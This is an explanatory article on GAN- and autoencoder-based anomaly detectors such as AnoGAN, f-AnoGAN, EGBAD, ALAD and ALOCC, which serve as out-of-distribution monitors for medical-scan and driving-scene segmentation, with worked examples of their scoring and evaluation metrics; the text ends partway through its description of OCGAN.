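# GAN-based anomaly detection for medical and driving images, and its reliability as a safety monitor

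## What the detector is asked to do

An image anomaly detector gives each image an anomaly score, a number that is higher the more the image differs from a collection of ordinary ones. Since 2017, many researchers have built such detectors from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are pairs of neural networks trained together to produce images resembling a training set. One proposed use is to run the detector alongside a second vision system, such as a program that outlines organs on a scan or labels the parts of a street scene. The detector would raise an alarm when that system receives an out-of-distribution (OOD) image, meaning one unlike those it was trained on. In this role the detector is a safety monitor, a component that checks a vision system during use and triggers a fallback when the system's output is not trustworthy.

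### A liver scan and a road

Anderson, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to outline the liver on computed tomography (CT) scans in *Automated Contouring of Contrast and Noncontrast Computed Tomography Liver Images*. At least one reviewing physician found 48 of its 50 outlines clinically acceptable, and in a blinded comparison the reviewers preferred 30 of the 50 to outlines drawn by hand. The network did badly on two scans. Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* that these scans contained ascites (fluid that collects in the abdomen) and a stent (a small tube that holds a duct or vessel open), neither of which appeared in the training data.

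Commercial products have similar trouble. *Evaluation and failure analysis of four commercial deep learning‐based autosegmentation software* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested four products on abdominal scans from 111 patients. In one patient whose liver lay against ascites, all the automatic outlines included the gallbladder and some of the fluid. Four of the six worst liver outlines from one product, and four of the eight worst from another, were from patients with a stent or drain in the bile ducts. Some of the disagreement over these outlines is about convention, because no guideline specifies whether the gas that often accompanies a stent counts as part of the liver.

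In the driving case, a network assigns every pixel of a camera image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as road, car or person. This is called semantic segmentation, and most such networks for driving learn the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a public set of street scenes. The benchmark in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) includes photographs of roads with stuffed toys, tree stumps and sleighs lying on them, and a sleigh fits none of the 19 classes.

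The network still gives the sleigh one of its known labels because its last step allows no other result. For each pixel, it computes one raw score per class, and a function called softmax turns these into positive probabilities that add up to one. Raw scores of 4 for road, 1 for car and 0 for vegetation become about 94%, 5% and 2%. A pixel on the sleigh also gets three raw scores, but training never constrained what they should be. Chan and colleagues note that these networks tend to be overconfident on objects absent from their training data, so we can't rely on the three scores being similar, which would at least indicate doubt.

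Some medical classifiers score each finding separately, so all the probabilities can be low at once, but the results can still mislead when the image is of the wrong body part. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (Wollek, Willem and colleagues, 2022) studies CheXnet, a chest X-ray classifier for 14 findings, and considers what happens when a radiology department sends it a knee X-ray by mistake. If any probability is high, the classifier wrongly indicates disease in the chest, and if all are low, the result looks the same as one for a healthy chest.

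### Why a second model, and why only ordinary images

Most anomaly detectors learn from ordinary images alone and flag images that differ too much from them. Training on anomalies is difficult because they are rare and nobody can list in advance everything that might lie on a road. *Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that anomalies often coincide with failures or hazards, which makes labelling them expensive. Learning from ordinary images requires a training set that is clean and covers ordinary variation well, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025). If an anomaly is hidden in the set, the detector learns to treat it as normal, and gaps in the set make some harmless images look strange.

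The case for training on ordinary images is not conclusive. Wollek and colleagues measured detectors by AUROC (defined below), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using the classifier's largest raw score gave 0.726. A distance computed on the classifier's internal features gave 0.982 without a second network, and adding non-chest images to the classifier's training gave 0.999. But the added images included X-rays of other body parts, the same kind of image used in the test. Training on ordinary images is easiest to justify when nobody has foreseen what kind of anomaly will appear.

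### GANs, autoencoders and reconstruction error

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN with a comparison to counterfeiters and police. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and returns its estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the image came from the training data and not from G. Both networks train on one quantity:

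V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real images x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random lists z

Training adjusts D to make V large and G to make V small, which is why the problem is written "min over G, max over D" and called minimax. Suppose D gives 0.9 to a real retinal scan and 0.2 to a generated one. Then V is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or −0.33. If G improves until D gives a generated scan 0.6, V falls to log 0.9 + log 0.4, or −1.02.

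Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator D returns p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p is the density of real images at x and q is the density of generated ones. The whole game reaches its optimum when p and q are equal. D then returns 1/2 for every image, and V equals −log 4, about −1.39. The formula determines D only where real or generated images occur, which matters if D itself is used as a detector.

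The proof also assumes networks of unlimited capacity. In practice, the programmer alternates between a few updates of D and one of G. The programmer also often changes G's goal to maximizing log D(G(z)), because the original term gives G almost no signal early in training, when D easily rejects G's images. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the minimax version as mostly of theoretical interest. If G trains too long without an update to D, it may map many different lists z to the same image and lose the variety of the training set.

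The list z is the latent code, a short description from which the generator makes an image. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017) trained a GAN on 64-by-64-pixel patches of retinal scans from healthy subjects. Each code yields one plausible patch of healthy retina, and nearby codes yield similar patches. A new patch is suspect when no code yields anything close to it.

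An autoencoder instead uses one network, the encoder, to compress an image into a code, and another, the decoder, to rebuild the image from that code. Compressing the 4,096 pixel values of a retinal patch into, say, 64 numbers forces the two networks to keep what healthy patches have in common, such as the layers of the retina. The hope is that a pocket of fluid will be missing from the rebuilt image. An adversarially trained autoencoder adds a discriminator, which scores the codes or the rebuilt images during training.

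With either model, the simplest anomaly score is the reconstruction error, the difference between an image and the version the model rebuilds. For example, if an image has four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4, and the model rebuilds them as 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, the absolute differences add up to 0.4. All of that error comes from the third pixel, so the per-pixel differences also show where the image is odd.

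### Three tasks that share a name

The word "anomaly" covers at least three jobs, and success at one is weak evidence about the others.

Schlegl and colleagues use their detector to find disease. It counts as correct when it gives a high score to a patch containing retinal fluid. The detector is itself the diagnostic aid, and no other model is involved.

Detecting images of the wrong kind is closer to quality control than to finding disease. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (2020) lists three types: unrelated images, such as a wrist X-ray sent to a chest model; badly prepared images, such as a blurred image or a side view sent to a model for frontal views; and images showing a disease that was missing from the training data. The third type overlaps with finding disease, so the two tasks are easy to confuse.

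A safety monitor needs to warn that another model will err, so what it should flag depends on that model. Woodland and colleagues worked with a liver network whose 2,840 training scans included stents, ablation needles and surgical clips. A detector trained on healthy livers should give a stent a high anomaly score, even though stents are ordinary for this network. Their paper accordingly adopts a definition in which an image is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the model can't handle it, regardless of how the image looks.

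A detector's results can differ widely between tasks, as one earlier experiment shows. In *StyleGAN2-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Imaging*, Woodland, Wood and colleagues (2023) trained a GAN on 3,234 abdominal CT scans and used its reconstruction error as the score. With the best of their three error measures, AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for telling liver images from brain, lung, head-and-neck and cervix images. It fell to 0.70 for liver images with needles and 0.66 for liver images with ascites. Ascites is one of the two conditions on which Anderson's network failed, so the detector was weakest close to the cases where a clinician would most want it. All these figures measure how well the detector picked out images by their content, and the experiment did not check whether a liver network got those images wrong.

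### New objects and changed conditions

Hodge and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change that can make an image unusual. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not, for example when a vision model trained on daytime images runs at night. In medicine, a new scanner is a typical cause. In a semantic shift, the labels themselves change, for example because a new class of object appears.

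The distinction matters because it affects whether an alarm is needed. A car at night is still a car, so the network has the correct label available and may well choose it, and an alarm may be unnecessary. Every available label is wrong for the sleigh, so an alarm is justified whatever the network outputs. The liver scans are an intermediate case. Ascites may be new to the network, but every pixel is still either "liver" or "not liver", so a correct outline exists.

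Driving benchmarks have mostly tested whether detectors can find new objects. Chan and colleagues do not count a car in an unfamiliar colour as an anomaly, and they left 85 photographs of night scenes and extreme weather out of their experiments because the conditions differed so much from the training data. Because it can be unclear whether an object is new (a rickshaw might count as a car), they added a second test in which the detector must find any obstacle on the road, familiar or not. An older dataset, LostAndFound, counts children and bicycles as anomalies although both appear in the Cityscapes training images. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduced a benchmark that combines unknown objects with varied weather.

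### Measuring a detector

The detector raises an alarm when an image's score exceeds a chosen operating threshold. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of unusual images that trigger an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary images that do. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

Take three ordinary images with scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and three unusual ones with scores 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9.

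| Threshold | Unusual images flagged | Ordinary images flagged | True positive rate (recall) | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.45 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC is also the chance that a random unusual image scores higher than a random ordinary one. Here, three unusual and three ordinary images form nine pairs. The unusual scores 0.9 and 0.8 each exceed all three ordinary scores, while 0.5 exceeds 0.2 and 0.4 but not 0.7. The unusual image scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so AUROC is about 0.89.

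AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it does not describe the detector at the threshold a hospital would use. Woodland and colleagues (2024) therefore also report the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 90% of unusual images. In the example, the detector must catch all three unusual images to reach 90%, which gives a false positive rate of 0.33. Hodge and colleagues recommend writing safety requirements in this form, as a maximum false positive rate at a stated true positive rate.

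AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. One common way to compute it is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each unusual image. In the example, those precisions are 1, 1 and 0.75, so AUPRC is 0.92. If each ordinary score belonged to 100 images instead of one, AUROC would stay at 0.89. But catching the third unusual image would cause 100 false alarms, so precision there would be 3 in 103 and AUPRC would fall to 0.68.

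AUPRC depends on how rare the anomalies are, so values from different datasets are hard to compare. Anomalous pixels make up about 14% of the scored pixels in one of the two test sets that Chan and colleagues built, and about 0.3% in the other. Random guessing would give an AUPRC of roughly 0.14 on the first and 0.003 on the second.

The Dice score measures the vision system, not the detector. It is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. If a physician marks 100 pixels as liver, a network marks 90, and 80 pixels are in both, Dice is 160/190, or 0.84. Fan and colleagues tested four commercial products, whose median liver scores were between 0.92 and 0.95. The worst single outline scored 0.67. Dice is insensitive to small boundary errors, so they also measured the distance between outlines.

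A Dice cutoff can also define which images a detector should flag. In their 2024 experiments, Woodland and colleagues normally counted an image as OOD for a given liver network if that network's outline scored below 0.95, a level above which clinicians would rarely need to edit the result. They repeated the tests with a cutoff of 0.80, which they regard as acceptable for clinical use. At that cutoff, an image scoring 0.90 no longer counts as OOD. Low scores do not always have a visible cause. In *Training robust T1-weighted magnetic resonance imaging liver segmentation models*, a review of 35 liver images with Dice below 0.8 found motion artefacts in nine, ascites with a shrunken, cirrhotic liver in eight, and no unusual pathology in seven.

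## Searching a generator for the closest ordinary image

A trained generator turns a code into an image, but a detector starts from an image and needs the code. GAN training does not provide a way to get from image to code, so Schlegl and colleagues' detector, AnoGAN, searches for the code. The remaining mismatch between the generated image and the original is the anomaly score.

The idea for AnoGAN came from image completion, according to *Anomaly detection and unsupervised learning*, a MedUni Vienna page by the laboratory where the work began. A completion program searches for a code whose generated image matches the intact part of a damaged photograph, then fills the hole with the corresponding part of that image. AnoGAN instead searches for a match to the whole image and measures abnormality by how poor the best match is.

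### The AnoGAN search

After training, both networks stay fixed, so that the generator can't adapt to a lesion while the search is running. For each new patch x, the program then does the following:

1. It draws a random code z and generates the image G(z).
2. It computes a loss, which is larger the more G(z) differs from x.
3. It computes the gradient, which gives for each number in the code how fast the loss would rise if that number rose.
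4. It moves each number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. It repeats this for 500 steps and takes the final loss as the score.

Suppose one number in the code is 0.30 and its gradient is 50. With a step size of 0.001, the program changes the number to 0.30 − 0.001 × 50 = 0.25, and the loss falls by about 2.5.

The loss has two parts. The residual loss compares pixels:

R = sum of |x − G(z)| over all pixels

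The feature-matching loss compares the two images inside the discriminator. Let f(x) be the list of numbers that an intermediate layer of the discriminator computes for x. Then

D = sum of |f(x) − f(G(z))| over all numbers in that layer

Here D denotes a mismatch between two images, whereas earlier it denoted the discriminator's output. The image-completion method used that output directly, penalizing a generated image that the discriminator classified as fake. This older loss depends on x only indirectly because it measures whether G(z) looks real, whereas feature matching compares G(z) with x.

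The anomaly score combines both parts at the last step of the search:

A(x) = (1 − λ)R(x) + λD(x), with λ = 0.1

In an invented example, the search for a healthy patch ends at R = 120 and D = 40, giving a score of 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 40 = 112. A patch with fluid might end at R = 310 and D = 90, giving 279 + 9 = 288. Averaged over the 4,096 pixels of a patch, the residuals R are differences of about 0.03 and 0.08 per pixel on a brightness scale from −1 to 1.

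In this example, pixel differences supply over 95% of both scores. The actual balance depends on λ and on the number and size of the values in the chosen layer. Schlegl and colleagues set λ through earlier experiments on a dataset of faces rather than tuning it to retinas. *A Survey on GANs for Anomaly Detection* (Di Mattia, Galeone and colleagues, 2019) points out that the score also has no upper limit and is not a probability. A score of 288 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of healthy patches.

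### The retinal experiment

The scans were optical coherence tomography (OCT) volumes, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section using reflected light. Schlegl and colleagues trained on 270 volumes from healthy subjects, selected because they contained no fluid. Software located the top and bottom of the retina in each scan and flattened the image, which removed much of the variation in tilt and shape. They then cut one million training patches from random positions in the flattened scans.

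The test set had 8,192 patches from another 10 healthy cases and 10 cases with retinal fluid. A patch counted as anomalous if experts had marked at least one of its pixels as fluid. The comparison included AnoGAN's search with the older loss, an adversarially trained autoencoder, and the discriminator's output without any search.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
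| AnoGAN | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| Same GAN, older loss | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Discriminator output alone | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

The last three columns use one threshold per detector, the one that maximizes recall minus false positive rate. Schlegl and colleagues chose these thresholds using the test results, which somewhat inflates the results for all four detectors. Even so, AnoGAN missed 27% of the patches with fluid.

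The new loss barely improved on the older one. Both detectors use the residual term, and Schlegl and colleagues attribute the small difference to how well that term works on its own. The autoencoder did worse because it tended to adapt to anomalous images and reproduce them too closely. A later section explains why the discriminator's output alone is a weak score.

Because the experts had marked only fluid, some correct alarms counted as errors. AnoGAN also picked out hyperreflective foci, small bright spots that can accompany retinal disease, but a patch with foci and no fluid counted as ordinary.

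A larger problem is that the 8,192 patches came from only 20 people, or about 410 patches per person. Patches from one eye share its anatomy and scan quality, so they are far from independent tests. Even if a detector caught all 10 diseased cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 69%, by the usual 95% confidence interval. Similarly, if one healthy eye in 20 has a harmless oddity that sets off the detector, there is a 60% chance that none of 10 healthy eyes has it.

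The experiment supports the claim that a GAN trained without any examples of fluid can rank most fluid patches above most ordinary ones. The gap between 0.89 and 0.73 is hard to dismiss because every detector scored the same patches, but the gap between 0.89 and 0.88 is too small to interpret with so few patients.

The false positive rate of 0.11 applies to each patch, so a fluid-free scan cut into 100 patches would produce about 11 false alarms. A clinic would need a rule for combining patch scores into one decision about the scan, and the AUROC of 0.89 does not measure how well such a rule would work.

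### How a failed search makes a healthy patch look diseased

A healthy patch would have a residual of exactly zero only if the generator and the search were both perfect, as Schlegl and colleagues note. In practice the score has two components:

score = mismatch at the best possible code + extra mismatch because the search ended at a worse code

The extra mismatch depends on where the search starts and stops. If the search stalls at R = 310 and D = 90, the healthy patch that scored 112 instead scores 288, similar to the patch with fluid. The generator could have produced a closer match, but the search ended before finding it.

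Searches stall because the gradient measures only the effect of very small changes to the code. For example, a simple generator might draw one bright layer, four pixels thick, on a dark background, with a single number in the code setting the layer's vertical position. If the new image has its layer at row 40 and the search starts at row 10, the two layers don't overlap, so moving the generated one to row 11 leaves the pixel difference unchanged. The gradient is zero, and the search stays at row 10 for all 500 steps. Real codes contain many numbers, which usually gives the search other ways to make progress, and flattening the retina removes many differences in layer position. But the search still isn't guaranteed to reach the best code.

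Search error lowers AUROC because the amount it adds to the score varies from patch to patch. If every search added the same amount, the ranking, and therefore AUROC, would not change. For example, if a subtle lesion scores 150 and healthy patches score 112 after a good search, one bad search that adds 60 to a healthy patch raises it to 172, above the lesion.

Running the search from several random codes and keeping the lowest score would reduce this error, but each extra run takes as long as the first. *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection* (Zenati, Romain and colleagues, 2018) reports that AnoGAN took about 10.5 seconds to process a batch of 32 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, or a third of a second per image. A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds, so even a single search per frame on images this small would be about ten times too slow.

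### f-AnoGAN: an encoder in place of the search

The Vienna group's own remedy, *f-AnoGAN* (Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues, 2019), adds a third network, an encoder E, that estimates the code in one pass. The group first trains a GAN on healthy images and then trains the encoder to work with it.

The model is a Wasserstein GAN. Its discriminator returns an unbounded score instead of a probability, and training raises that score for real images and lowers it for generated ones. A penalty keeps the score from changing too steeply between similar images. This tends to give the generator a usable training signal even when the discriminator easily separates real from generated images.

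There are three ways to train the encoder, as *Prediction of cardiovascular events after carotid endarterectomy using pathological images* mentions in applying the method to artery tissue. Their names trace the path of the data, with z for a code and i for an image:

- In "ziz" training, the program draws a random code, generates its image, encodes that image and compares the resulting code with the original. The correct answer is always known, but the encoder practises only on generated images.
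- In "izi" training, the program encodes a real healthy image, rebuilds it with the generator and compares the pixels.
- "izi_f" training adds a comparison of discriminator features to the comparison of pixels.

*AutoQC-Bench*, a benchmark for quality control in microscopy, sets out the izi_f loss. For a healthy image x with n pixels, and a discriminator layer with m numbers, it is

L = (1/n) × sum of (x − G(E(x)))² + (κ/m) × sum of (f(x) − f(G(E(x))))²

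Training lowers the average of L over healthy images, and κ sets the weight of the feature term. In the earlier four-pixel example of reconstruction error, only the third pixel differed, by 0.4, so the pixel term is 0.4²/4 = 0.04. If the layer outputs 1.0 and 0.5 for the original image and 0.8 and 0.5 for the rebuilt one, the feature term is 0.2²/2 = 0.02. With κ = 1, the loss is 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06.

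The same expression serves as the anomaly score on new images, so the encoder is trained on healthy images to lower the score that healthy images should later receive. AnoGAN had no such training, and Di Mattia and colleagues list as one of its weaknesses that its GAN is trained without accounting for the need to map images back to codes.

AnoGAN's score adds up absolute differences, so one pixel that is off by 0.4 counts as much as four pixels that are each off by 0.1. f-AnoGAN squares the differences, so the same pixel counts as much as sixteen of those pixels. A small, bright lesion therefore stands out more in f-AnoGAN's score against slight errors spread across the patch. Dividing by n and m also keeps the pixels or the features from counting more just because there are more of them.

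In the original experiments on retinal OCT, f-AnoGAN outperformed the alternatives its developers tried, and two retina experts could not tell its generated images from real healthy ones. The experts' test covered only the generator, which can produce convincing retinas even when the encoder picks the wrong one for a given patient.

The speed gain is easier to establish, because one pass through each network replaces 500 rounds of generating and correcting. According to *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*, a review of work on retinal disease, the single pass makes real-time detection feasible.

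The encoder can also miss the closest ordinary image, because it makes a single estimate without checking it against the input, whereas AnoGAN's search adjusts its estimate at every step. Because training minimizes the average error, the estimate should be good for common healthy patches but may be poor for rare ones. The survey *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* reports that f-AnoGAN still has trouble with fine detail. Missing detail raises the residual even in healthy tissue, and these errors can hide a faint lesion.

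### EGBAD: training the encoder alongside the generator

A year before f-AnoGAN, Zenati, Foo and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient GAN-Based Anomaly Detection*, had already replaced the search with an encoder. Their detector, EGBAD, trains all three networks together in an arrangement called a bidirectional GAN, or BiGAN. Its discriminator receives an image and a code as a pair. In one kind of pair, the image x is real and the code E(x) comes from the encoder. In the other, the code z is random and the image G(z) comes from the generator. The training quantity is

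V = average of log D(x, E(x)) over real images x + average of log(1 − D(G(z), z)) over random codes z

Training adjusts D to raise V, and adjusts G and E to lower it. This pushes the encoder towards reversing the generator. Suppose the generator turns code A into a thin retina and code B into a thick one. If the encoder gave code A to a real thick retina, the discriminator could tell that this pair came from the encoder, because the generator never pairs code A with a thick retina. At the theoretical optimum, the encoder's pairs and the generator's pairs no longer differ.

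The score has the same form as AnoGAN's, with a weight of 0.9 on the pixel difference between x and G(E(x)) and 0.1 on a term from the discriminator. That term can be either the discriminator's classification of the pair or a difference in features. *Efficient Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Network for Breast Ultrasound Imaging* uses the same weights in a detector trained on normal breast images.

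Zenati and colleagues tested EGBAD on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, treating each digit in turn as the anomaly and training on the other nine. EGBAD achieved a higher AUPRC than AnoGAN and was roughly 830 times faster, taking about 8 milliseconds per batch compared with 6,657.

The accuracy figures need more caution than the timings. For AnoGAN on a second dataset, of network traffic, Zenati and colleagues list a precision of 0.879, a recall of 0.830 and an F1 of 0.887. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it can't exceed both. Those two figures give an F1 of about 0.853, which would widen EGBAD's lead.

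Di Mattia and colleagues rebuilt several GAN detectors, correcting errors that the original developers had pointed out. Their corrected EGBAD performed worse than the published design with its known errors. EGBAD's measured accuracy may therefore depend partly on details of the code that the theory does not explain.

### ALAD and cycle consistency

A BiGAN's encoder reverses the generator only if training reaches the optimum, which training often doesn't. The reconstruction G(E(x)) can then differ visibly from x even when x is ordinary. A detector that scores this difference gives a healthy image a high score, just as it would after a failed search.

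Zenati and colleagues designed ALAD (adversarially learned anomaly detection) to reduce this error. It adds a requirement called cycle consistency, meaning that an image converted to a code and back should match the original, and so should a code converted to an image and back. Two extra discriminators enforce this. One learns to distinguish the pair (x, x) from (x, G(E(x))), which pushes the encoder E and generator G to make the rebuilt image indistinguishable from the original. The other does the same for codes, using the pairs (z, z) and (z, E(G(z))). ALAD also applies spectral normalization, which rescales each layer's weights to limit how sharply a network's output can change.

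For the score, ALAD passes both image pairs through the discriminator that compares images and adds up the absolute differences between their features:

A(x) = sum of |f(x, x) − f(x, G(E(x)))|

Zenati and colleagues avoid using that discriminator's final output because, with perfect training, the rebuilt images would match the originals and the discriminator could not distinguish them.

ALAD was tested on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as automobiles and ships. Each test treated one class as ordinary and the other nine as anomalies. The table gives the average AUROC for AnoGAN and for ALAD with four anomaly scores.

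| Detector and score | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| AnoGAN | 0.541 | 0.595 |
| ALAD, features (the proposed score) | 0.575 | 0.607 |
| ALAD, absolute pixel differences | 0.578 | 0.607 |
| ALAD, Euclidean pixel distance | 0.583 | 0.601 |
| ALAD, discriminator's verdict | 0.504 | 0.540 |

ALAD took 10.5 milliseconds to process a batch of 32 images, about a thousandth of AnoGAN's time, but its accuracy was not far above guessing on either SVHN or CIFAR-10. Its learned features worked no better than plain pixel differences on these images, and the discriminator's output was close to useless on SVHN. ALAD scored 0.012 higher than AnoGAN on CIFAR-10, but the reported spread around its own average was 0.12. Isolation forest, an older method that uses no neural network, scored 0.603 on CIFAR-10.

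Adding spectral normalization and the discriminator for codes raised AUROC from 0.519 to 0.575 on SVHN and from 0.570 to 0.607 on CIFAR-10. Zenati and colleagues regard the CIFAR-10 gain as minimal.

Some of ALAD's worst results came from anomalies that it rebuilt too well. When the digit 3 was the ordinary class, the rebuilt 2s and 5s looked somewhat like a 3 but stayed close to the originals, so their anomaly scores were low. When automobiles were the ordinary class, rebuilt trucks and ships looked like cars but still matched the originals fairly well. Better encoding can't fix this, because an ordinary image close to the anomaly exists.

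AnoGAN's performance depends heavily on the kind of image. It reached 0.89 on retinal patches but 0.595 on CIFAR-10. Flattened patches of healthy retina look much alike, whereas CIFAR-10's photographs of automobiles vary in colour, angle and background. A generator that can reproduce all that variety can also produce close matches for many images that contain no car. Street scenes vary at least as much, so the retinal result is a poor guide to how well a latent search would work on them.

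## Autoencoders trained against a discriminator

While EGBAD and f-AnoGAN add an encoder to a GAN, other detectors add a discriminator to an autoencoder. An autoencoder trained only to rebuild its training images tends to produce blurry images, which raises the reconstruction error even on ordinary images. Its training also doesn't control what the decoder produces from codes between those of the training images, so the decoder may turn such a code into an image of almost anything.

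Designers have given the discriminator different inputs to deal with these problems. It receives latent codes in the adversarial autoencoder and reconstructed images in ALOCC, AnoVAEGAN and GANomaly. OCGAN has two discriminators, one for latent codes and one for images.

### Judging the codes

In *Adversarial Autoencoders*, Makhzani, Shlens and colleagues (2015) used a discriminator to control how codes are distributed. The programmer first chooses a simple distribution for the codes to follow, called the prior. A common choice is a bell curve centred on zero for each number in the code. The program then repeats three steps on small batches of training images:

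1. It updates the encoder and decoder to lower the reconstruction error.
2. It gives the discriminator random draws from the prior along with codes from the encoder, and updates the discriminator to tell them apart.
3. It updates the encoder so that the discriminator classifies the encoder's codes as draws from the prior.

Suppose each code is a single number, and the prior puts about 68% of draws between −1 and 1. If the encoder gives every training image a code between 3 and 5, the discriminator can easily tell codes from draws, and step 3 moves the codes towards zero. Once the two distributions match, any likely draw from the prior is close to some training codes, so the decoder should turn the draw into a plausible image.

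A variational autoencoder (VAE) has the same goal but replaces the discriminator with a penalty in the loss for codes that depart from the prior. Makhzani and colleagues compared the two on handwritten digits, using two-number codes so that they could plot them. The adversarial autoencoder's codes filled the region without holes, while the VAE's left several small gaps. Training the discriminator also requires only samples from the prior, whereas computing the VAE's penalty requires the prior's exact formula.

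The original design was proposed for uses including clustering and classification with few labels, but not anomaly detection, so it has no anomaly score. The simplest score to add is the reconstruction error. Another is how improbable an image's code is among the codes of ordinary images. A conformal version, covered in a later section, decides when to raise an alarm by comparing new images with ordinary ones held out from training.

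Both scores can miss anomalies, because training constrains only the codes of ordinary images. The encoder may map an image of a retina with fluid to a code in the middle of the prior, and the decoder may then reconstruct the fluid. The adversarial autoencoder in the AnoGAN experiment had this problem.

### Judging the rebuilt image

ALOCC, the detector in *Adversarially Learned One-Class Classifier for Novelty Detection* by Sabokrou, Khalooei and colleagues (2018), uses the discriminator both to train the autoencoder and to score new images. During training, the program adds random noise to an ordinary image x, and the autoencoder produces a cleaned version x̂. The discriminator D learns to return a high value for x and a low value for x̂. The autoencoder learns to raise D(x̂) while staying close to the original, by lowering

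L = adversarial loss + 0.4 × sum of (x − x̂)² over all pixels

For a new image, ALOCC computes D(x̂), and a low value indicates an anomaly. Sabokrou and colleagues also tested D(x), which scores the original image without rebuilding it. They expected D(x̂) to work better because the autoencoder cleans up ordinary images and distorts unusual ones. In an invented example, D might return 0.7 for an ordinary photograph and 0.5 for an unusual one, but 0.9 and 0.3 for their rebuilt versions. The gap grows from 0.2 to 0.6, which makes it easier to set a threshold between them.

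Reconstruction improved the results slightly. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 object categories, it raised AUROC from 0.932 to 0.942 when one category counted as normal, and from 0.913 to 0.923 when five did. On video of a pedestrian walkway, where cars and bicycles counted as anomalies, it lowered the equal error rate (the detector's error rate at the threshold where its miss rate equals its false-alarm rate) from 16% to 13%.

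Training has to stop before the autoencoder becomes so good that D can no longer distinguish x̂ from x, because D's output then stops being useful as a score. Sabokrou and colleagues stop when the reconstruction error on ordinary images falls below a small chosen threshold, a criterion they call subjective. They report that stopping too early leaves the networks immature and that overtraining produces poor reconstructions. It is hard to check whether a stopping point is good without anomalies to test on.

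AnoVAEGAN uses a discriminator only in training. Baur, Wiestler and colleagues (2018) designed it in *Deep Autoencoding Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images* to process whole slices of brain scans instead of small patches. It is a VAE with a discriminator for the rebuilt slices, and its encoder and decoder lower the loss

L = λ₁ × sum of |x − x̂| + λ₂ × KL − λ₃ × log D(x̂)

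The first term is the reconstruction error. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the VAE's penalty on codes that depart from the prior. The last term is smaller when D classifies the rebuilt slice as real, which encourages sharp, realistic slices. Training alternates between lowering this loss and updating D to separate real slices from rebuilt ones.

When the code was a single list of 512 numbers, the autoencoders lost the folds of the brain, so healthy folds looked like errors. Baur and colleagues instead arranged the code as a 16-by-16 grid with 64 numbers at each position, for a total of 16,384 numbers per slice of 65,536 pixels. Each position describes its own part of the slice.

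AnoVAEGAN's anomaly score is the absolute difference between the input x and its reconstruction x̂ at each pixel. The threshold is the 98th percentile of these errors on the training slices, so about 2% of healthy training pixels exceed it before filtering removes small or isolated differences. Baur and colleagues chose that percentile after looking at errors from both healthy and diseased brains. The discriminator seems to have contributed little, since the average Dice score for lesion outlines was 0.605 with it and 0.592 for the same VAE without it.

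### OCGAN: making every code ordinary

Perera, Nallapati and Xiang (2019) begin *OCGAN* with an autoencoder that was trained only on images of the digit 8 but also reconstructed 1s, 5s, 6s and 9s well. When they moved gradually from the code of one 8 to the code of another, some of the codes in between decoded to something like a 1. A real 1 can be encoded as one of these codes, and its reconstruction error is then low. To prevent this, they train the model until every possible code decodes to an 8, so that a 1 would come back as an 8 and have a large error.

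To make this feasible, OCGAN limits every number in the code to between −1 and 1, which confines the codes to a box. Four networks or pairs of networks then take part in training:

- The autoencoder receives ordinary images with added noise and learns to rebuild the clean originals.
- The latent discriminator learns to tell the encoder's codes from random points in the box. Training the encoder against it spreads the codes of ordinary images evenly through the box.
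- The visual discriminator learns to tell real images from images decoded from random points in the box. It does not receive rebuilt inputs, unlike the discriminators in ALOCC and AnoVAEGAN.
- A classifier helps to find codes that still decode badly. It learns to separate rebuilt ordinary images from images decoded from random codes.

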